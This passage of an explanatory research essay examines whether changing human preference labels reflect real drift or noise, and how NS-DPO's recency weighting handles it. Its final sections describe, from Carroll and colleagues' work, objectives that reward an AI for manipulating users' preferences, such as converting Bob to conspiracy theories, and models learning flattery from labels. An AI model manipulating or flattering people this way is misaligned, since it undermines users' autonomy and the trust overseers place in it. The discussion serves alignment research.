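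Social surveys follow people for much longer. The General Social Survey in the United States has asked the same people the same questions in three waves. If people's answers fluctuate around fixed views, their first and third answers should be as similar as their first and second. If people keep updating their views, the first and third should be less similar. *Measuring Change and Stability in Personal Culture Using Panel Data* tested this on 183 questions about attitudes and behaviour from panels between 2006 and 2014. The results were mixed but fit fixed views somewhat better.

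Vaisey and Kiley (2021), in *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, extended the analysis to more than 500 questions and found stronger evidence that most answers reflect dispositions settled before adulthood. However, *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) points to growing evidence from longer-running panels that attitudes change after major life transitions, and its model allows for both early imprinting and later change.

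If most people's attitudes are settled, public opinion changes mainly as younger generations replace older ones, which is slow compared with the months or few years a preference dataset covers. Preferences about AI answers could change faster, because few adults formed views about chatbots in childhood, and the facts behind some questions, such as how good language models are at mathematics, have changed within a few years.

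### New annotators and new instructions

A developer can replace an annotator pool much faster than the preferences of a population change. Researchers can estimate the effect of a replacement by having two groups label the same items and treating one group as the old pool and the other as the new one. *Whose Gold?* (2026) did this with MultiPref, which both ordinary crowdworkers and screened experts had labelled. The two groups chose opposite winners on 9.2% of the 2,885 items that needed no tie-breaking rule. On MT-Bench the figure was 8.5%.

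The groups differed more often when ties count as a separate verdict, with the majority label changing on 23.6% of MultiPref items and 30.5% of MT-Bench items. *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024) reports a similar pattern on 209 pairs of answers. Highly trained internal annotators and members of the public gave the same verdict on 70% of the pairs and opposite verdicts on only 4.5%. On the remaining quarter, one group saw a difference in quality and the other did not.

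In the simulations, ρ counts only opposite verdicts, and some of these arise by chance, because two samples of annotators from the same pool would also disagree occasionally. Replacing crowdworkers with experts therefore seems to reverse fewer than one pair in ten. Groups that differ in nationality or politics might well disagree more, particularly on contested questions.

Changes to labellers' instructions can have a sharper effect. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's early instruction-following model InstructGPT, reports that these instructions changed during the project. Labellers prioritised helpfulness to the user over truthfulness and harmlessness when labelling the training data, but prioritised truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations.

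This is a real counterpart to the simulated switch from helpfulness to safety. It is more extreme in one respect, because the new priorities applied only to the evaluations, and every training label followed the old ones (s = 1).

A change of priorities reverses a label only where the criteria conflict. If the more helpful answer is also the more harmful one on 5% of prompts, a complete change of priorities gives ρ = 0.05 across the dataset, although nearly every old label on those prompts could be outdated. Son and colleagues set ρ between 0.7 and 0.9 in their safety experiment, which would be realistic for a dataset made up mostly of such conflicts.

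A developer who changes the labelling instructions knows when they changed and which prompts they concern, so the developer doesn't need to infer a change point or discount every old label. Relabelling can still be expensive. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) note that developers may have to add or relabel safety data as models and their uses change. Their alternative, developed at OpenAI, uses a language model to grade answers against written rules and needs only a small amount of human data. When the policy changes, a developer can edit the rules.

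Outsiders seldom learn about such changes. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of developers' public documents, found that OpenAI's papers on GPT-4 and later models do not mention how labellers should rank conflicting objectives. An outside researcher who found that old and new labels disagreed would have trouble telling whether the instructions or the preferences had changed.

### What public archives record

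A researcher looking for drift in an archive needs dates, the text of the prompts and answers, and ideally a way to recognise the same annotator. Public releases tend to include only some of these. The log that Chen and colleagues used gives a date and an identifier for each of 1.8 million votes but no text. The Arena data in *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* record the date, language and type of task but not who voted. Singh and colleagues list a public set of 100,000 Arena votes with dates and prompts, about a twentieth of the number available without prompts.

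Chen and colleagues suggest a better design, in which a fixed set of prompts and answers stays in the stream of new items. The set would have to be fairly large. Suppose 80% of people favour one answer in every pair, and 10% of the pairs then reverse completely. Two labels for the same pair from the same period would disagree 32% of the time. An old label and a new one would disagree 68% of the time on the reversed pairs, but only about 36% of the time overall. Telling 36% from 32% reliably would take well over a thousand comparisons within periods and as many between them. The 75 repeats in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* were too few to detect the difference.

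Collecting several labels per pair at each date would make reversals easier to see, because a majority vote varies less than one annotator's label. It would also show which pairs had changed, which the Arena shares cannot show.

### How large a changed fraction to expect

For a broad mix of everyday prompts collected over about a year, the evidence supports a change in preference on perhaps 10% of comparisons or fewer. If more than about 6% of comparisons on Arena in 2024 had been randomly reversed, the effect would have been visible. Replacing one annotator pool with another reversed between 4.5% and 9.2% of pairs. Higher rates come from individuals who contradicted themselves within days, and random variation can explain most of those contradictions.

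The estimate is rough because it assumes that few of the reversals on Arena offset each other, and the fall in the stronger model's share during 2023 is consistent with a larger change in that year. Neither Arena nor the comparisons of annotator pools covered several years or focused on contested values. Still, no measurement of general preference data comes close to the values of 0.5 to 1 in the UltraFeedback experiment.

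With ρ = 0.1 and a change at step 81, only 8% of all labels would be outdated, which would be hard to notice among the ordinary errors in preference data.

Even when only a small fraction of preferences in a dataset have changed, opinion on one topic may have reversed completely. If questions about AI and mathematics make up 1% of a dataset and opinion on all of them has reversed, ρ is only 0.01. A model that gave the old answer to all of them would lose only one percentage point of overall accuracy, so a developer would have to test that topic separately to notice.

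## When treating a changed answer as noise is right

A developer might test the questions about AI and mathematics separately and find that the newest labels contradict the older ones. A model should follow the new labels if people have changed their minds, but treat them as noise if the annotators were tired, careless or misled by the labelling interface.

### The same labels, two explanations

Suppose a topic has many labels, spread evenly over 100 time steps, and the share favouring the confident answer is 10% up to step 80 and 90% from step 81 on. People may have changed their minds. Alternatively, a new interface may have preselected the confident answer from step 81, and hurried annotators left it selected. In that case, only 10% of people still prefer it.

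| Learner | Fitted share for the confident answer | Error if people changed their minds (true share 0.90) | Error if the interface caused the change (true share 0.10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.26 | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| NS-DPO, γ = 0.95 | 0.62 | 0.28 | 0.52 |

If people changed their minds, DPO averages their old and new labels and still ranks their old choice first. If the interface caused the change, NS-DPO fits the new labels and ranks the new choice first, even though people's preferences stayed the same. The labels and dates are identical in both cases, so no loss function that uses only them could produce the right ranking in both.

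Inattention spread evenly over the whole period moves the shares fitted by DPO and NS-DPO the same fraction of the way towards one half. Sampling error affects NS-DPO more, because it relies on fewer labels. Suppose the topic has only one label per step and 60% of people have always preferred the confident answer. DPO ranks the less preferred answer first about 2% of the time, while NS-DPO, with an effective sample of about 39 labels, does so about 10% of the time.

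### Asking the same question again

*MARTER* (Birnbaum and Wan, 2020) describes a way to separate changes of mind from errors. Researchers ask each question twice within every session, mixed in with other questions. They attribute disagreement within a session to error, and any extra disagreement between sessions to changed preferences.

The method rests on a model whose simplest form appears in *True-and-error models violate independence and yet they are testable* (Birnbaum, 2013). At any time, a person truly prefers one of the two options but picks the other by mistake with probability e, which is below one half. Two answers to the same question disagree when exactly one is a mistake, which has probability 2e(1 − e).

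Here is a constructed example. If e = 0.06, two answers disagree 2 × 0.06 × 0.94 = 11.3% of the time without any change of mind. Suppose answers given a year apart disagree 20% of the time, and let c be the fraction of answers on which the person's true preference has switched. Where it has switched, the two answers disagree unless exactly one is a mistake, so they disagree 88.7% of the time. Therefore

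0.20 = (1 − c) × 0.113 + c × (1 − 0.113)

c = (0.20 − 0.113) / (1 − 0.226) ≈ 0.11

People changed their minds on about 11% of the questions. Subtracting 11.3% from 20% would give 8.7%, which is too low because mistakes hide some of the changes. About half of the answers that disagree reflect a change of mind, and the other half a mistake.

The calculation assumes that:

- the error rate is the same for every question and on both dates
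- mistakes are independent of each other
- nobody changes their mind within a session
- nobody repeats an answer from memory

The estimated changed fraction depends heavily on the error rate. With the same 20% disagreement, it would be 17% if the error rate were 2%, but only 3% if the error rate were 10%. A developer who repeats questions a year apart but never within a session can't tell these cases apart. Even with 1,000 repeated questions of each kind, the 95% margin of error on the 11% estimate would be about 4 percentage points.

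The assumption that preferences stay fixed within a session may also be wrong. In *Value construction through sequential sampling explains serial dependencies in decision making*, participants chose between the same two snacks twice in one session. The more trials came between the two choices, the less often they matched. If some of those mismatches were real changes in preference, within-session disagreement overstates the error rate, and the estimate of c is too low. Memory has the opposite effect, because people who recall their first answer and repeat it look more reliable than they are.

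The developer also has to choose the repeated questions at random, because otherwise noise can look like a change in preference. *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm* simulated a common type of psychology experiment, in which people rate some items, choose between items they rated about equally, and then rate everything again. The simulated people's true preferences never changed, but random noise in their ratings still produced the pattern that such experiments treat as evidence of change.

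A developer who rechecks only suspicious labels risks a similar mistake. Suppose 90 of 100 annotators truly prefer a confident answer to a cautious one, and everyone picks the answer they don't prefer 6% of the time. About 15 will pick the cautious answer, and over a third of those picks will be mistakes. If the developer asks only these 15 again, about 38% will switch to the confident answer, although nobody has changed their mind.

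The changed fraction c includes changes in both directions. If 8% of people move from the cautious answer to the confident one and 3% move the other way, c is 11%, but the share who prefer the confident answer rises by only 5 percentage points. A model trained on everyone's labels needs to learn only that net change.

### Whether the new answer lasts

Khan and Sadaoui state in *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) that a new pattern must stay stable for some time before a detector can distinguish drift from noise. For repeated questions, this means asking a third time. The developer can then count how often the third answer matches the second among people whose first two answers differ.

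If opinions are fixed and the first two answers differ because of a mistake, either one is equally likely to be the mistake, so a third answer would match the second one half of the time. In the constructed example, it would match 72% of the time if the changes of mind lasted and 28% of the time if everyone who changed their mind later changed back.

In Vaisey and Kiley's related test on the General Social Survey, a model of fixed views with temporary fluctuations fitted better in 71% of cases, and a model of lasting change fitted better in 16%. The lasting-change model fitted better in every panel for only three questions. One was whether the respondent had a gun at home, and households that acquire a gun normally keep it.

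Vaisey and Kiley conclude that the default assumption should be that a changed survey answer won't last. So when a single annotator contradicts an earlier label, it is reasonable to start by treating the difference as noise. This is less reasonable when many people move in the same direction after a public event, which Vaisey and Kiley identify as the main setting for lasting change. Rapid progress in AI could be such an event for questions about what AI can do.

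When a change comes late, the developer must either delay training to confirm it or guess. If labels start to differ at step 96, for example, there are only five steps of evidence. Some of the detectors that Khan and Sadaoui review use two thresholds for this reason. One, EDDM, tracks the distance between a model's successive errors. When errors start to get closer together, it begins storing recent examples, and it resets the model only if the trend continues. Similarly, a developer could respond to a first warning by collecting more labels on the affected topic before giving the newest ones extra weight.

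### Whether dates improve predictions

Another test is to train one model that gives older labels less weight and one that weights all labels equally, then compare how well they predict labels collected afterwards. The first model should do better if preferences have drifted, but not if the changed answers are only scattered errors, because then the dates contain no useful information. The developer can also shuffle the dates of the training labels and repeat the test, which should remove any advantage that came from the dates.

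A developer who compares only accuracy can miss drift. In the example with a change at step 81, suppose the developer trains on steps 1 to 90 and tests on steps 91 to 100. The new labels are 11% of the training data for that topic and receive 41% of the weight under NS-DPO. Both methods still rank the cautious answer first, so both get only 10% of the test labels right. The developer would see the drift by comparing average loss on the test labels, which is 0.83 for NS-DPO and 1.52 for DPO, because NS-DPO gives the confident answer a probability of 0.42 and DPO gives it 0.19.

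In that example, the developer can't tell the two explanations apart by checking whether the new labels persist or whether a model that follows them predicts later labels better. If the interface preselects the confident answer from step 81 on, both will be true for as long as that interface is in use. To find the cause, the developer would have to change the conditions, for example by showing some annotators the old interface or giving them shorter sessions.

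### What choices leave out

The kidney-allocation study by Keswani and colleagues contains a real case of this ambiguity. Over several sessions, many participants came to rely on fewer facts about each patient. The recorded choices fit two explanations. Participants may have been mentally tired and saved effort by attending only to the most important facts. Or, because people also form preferences by making choices, they may have started with a complicated way of deciding and simplified it as they learned what mattered to them. Keswani and colleagues argue that an AI should generally follow the second kind of change and, depending on the context, perhaps not the first.

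Keswani and colleagues draw a similar distinction between training methods. Reweighting recent labels, as NS-DPO does, could suit legitimate changes, while noise-robust losses suit random variation. To choose between them, a developer has to know why people's answers changed, and a dataset of choices doesn't record that. The researchers therefore call for data on people's reasons.

The reasons annotators give for changing an answer may also be unreliable, since they might invent a plausible explanation when asked. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked 50 people to choose between pairs of AI answers and then explain their choices. In 200 trials, the explanation page secretly showed the answer they had rejected as the one they had picked. Participants failed to notice 91% of these swaps. One person had chosen an answer that linked Lucifer's title "morning star" to the planet Venus. When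 shown the other answer, which wrongly calls Lucifer a planet, this person praised it as specific and accurate.

A record of what happened between the two answers would help distinguish a considered change from noise. Participants in the study by Gebreegziabher and colleagues who revised their ratings of chatbot conversations attributed the changes to things like checking outside sources. Evidence that someone checked a source is a better sign of a considered change than an explanation alone, though people can misread sources.

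A developer who filters out inconsistent annotators as noise may also be removing a point of view. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on whether content was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. If their inconsistency had been random and unrelated to their views, removing them should have had little effect on most majorities.

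### Which preference to follow

Even a complete record of people's reasons would not settle which of their preferences a model should serve. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks an AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food and later asks it to order fast food. The assistant has to choose between respecting her present choice and respecting a commitment she made because she expected to be tempted.

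A third position is to follow the preference she would hold on reflection. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes judging a course of action by whether the person still supports it later, given the preferences they hold then. This allows for regret about choices that felt good in the moment. But the result depends on the timing of the evaluation, and what happened in between may have shaped the later preferences.

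Carroll and colleagues worry mainly that the AI itself may cause a person's preferences to change. If Alice's assistant is trained to maximise her future satisfaction, it may learn that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging her to eat well. Alice ends up satisfied, but her earlier self would have been horrified. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives for an AI that acts over several steps while a person's preferences change.

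| Objective | Preferences that judge the AI's actions | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those the person holds at each step | Can reward making people easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | Those the person holds at the end | Ignores objections from before the AI's influence |
| Initial reward | Those the person holds at the start | Can lock people into old views |
| Natural shifts reward | Those the person would have held without the AI | Gives up on the AI helping people improve their views |
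| Constrained real-time reward | Those held at each step, provided the AI doesn't alter how they develop | May leave the AI little it can do |
| Myopic reward | Those held now, looking one step ahead | Can still favour clickbait |
| Privileged reward | One set that the designer considers correct | Someone has to choose that set |
| ParetoUD | Every set the person could come to hold | May allow only inaction |

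ParetoUD, one of the paper's proposals, is a way of combining preferences. It allows the AI to influence someone only if every version of that person would rate the result at least as highly as the result of the AI doing nothing.

The real-time objective can reward an AI for changing a person's preferences. Bob dislikes conspiracy theories, so he rates the first one an AI shows him −100. The exposure turns him into a believer, and he rates each later one +100. After three steps the total is +100, which is more than doing nothing would have earned, so the AI does best by converting him.

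The same numbers could describe a student who hates the first violin lesson and loves the later ones, and most people would approve of that influence. Carroll and colleagues point out that changing the story without changing the mathematics can make an influence look desirable. The correct objective may therefore be impossible to identify from the ratings alone. They conclude that each of the eight objectives either risks undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical, and they see no neat resolution.

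### The position NS-DPO takes

Son and colleagues compare their approach to two of these objectives. It resembles privileged reward because it treats people's preferences at the present time, T, as the most important. It also resembles initial reward because the trained model stays fixed, so later users interact with a model aligned to their past preferences.

One argument for favoring the newest labels is that people who use a model soon after training are likely to share the preferences in those labels. Favoring them also spares the developer from judging whether each person had a good reason to change their mind. DPO's equal weighting of labels is no more neutral, because it weights each period's preferences by how many labels the developer happened to collect then.

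The main argument against weighting labels by recency is that newer labels aren't necessarily more legitimate. NS-DPO gives the most weight to the newest labels, whether people gave them after careful thought or at the end of a long shift. It also doesn't detect whether an earlier model shaped those preferences. Suppose such a model came into wide use at step 51 and its users grew to like its style. The labels from before then are the only record of what people preferred without its influence, and with γ = 0.95 they receive 7% of the total weight.

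Asking people again would not necessarily reveal the influence. Carroll and colleagues point out that someone whose preferences an AI has locked in may express the same preferences when the developer retrains the reward model. In the example of Bob, fresh labels would show that he sincerely wants more conspiracy theories.

NS-DPO trains on a fixed set of past labels, so its loss doesn't directly reward a model for changing what people will prefer later, which is one of the dangers Carroll and colleagues describe. But the model can still learn persuasive habits from the labels. Carroll and colleagues note that people judge a chatbot's answer after reading it, which can reward flattery or an authoritative tone. If annotators have recently become more susceptible to either, discounting the old labels would teach the model that habit faster.

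A developer can choose preferences more deliberately by collecting a small set of labels under better conditions, with short sessions, time to check facts, and a second look some days later. The developer could then use these labels to set how strongly to discount the old ones. This would still mean choosing whose preferences to favour, but the choice would be based on considered judgements instead of whichever labels came last.
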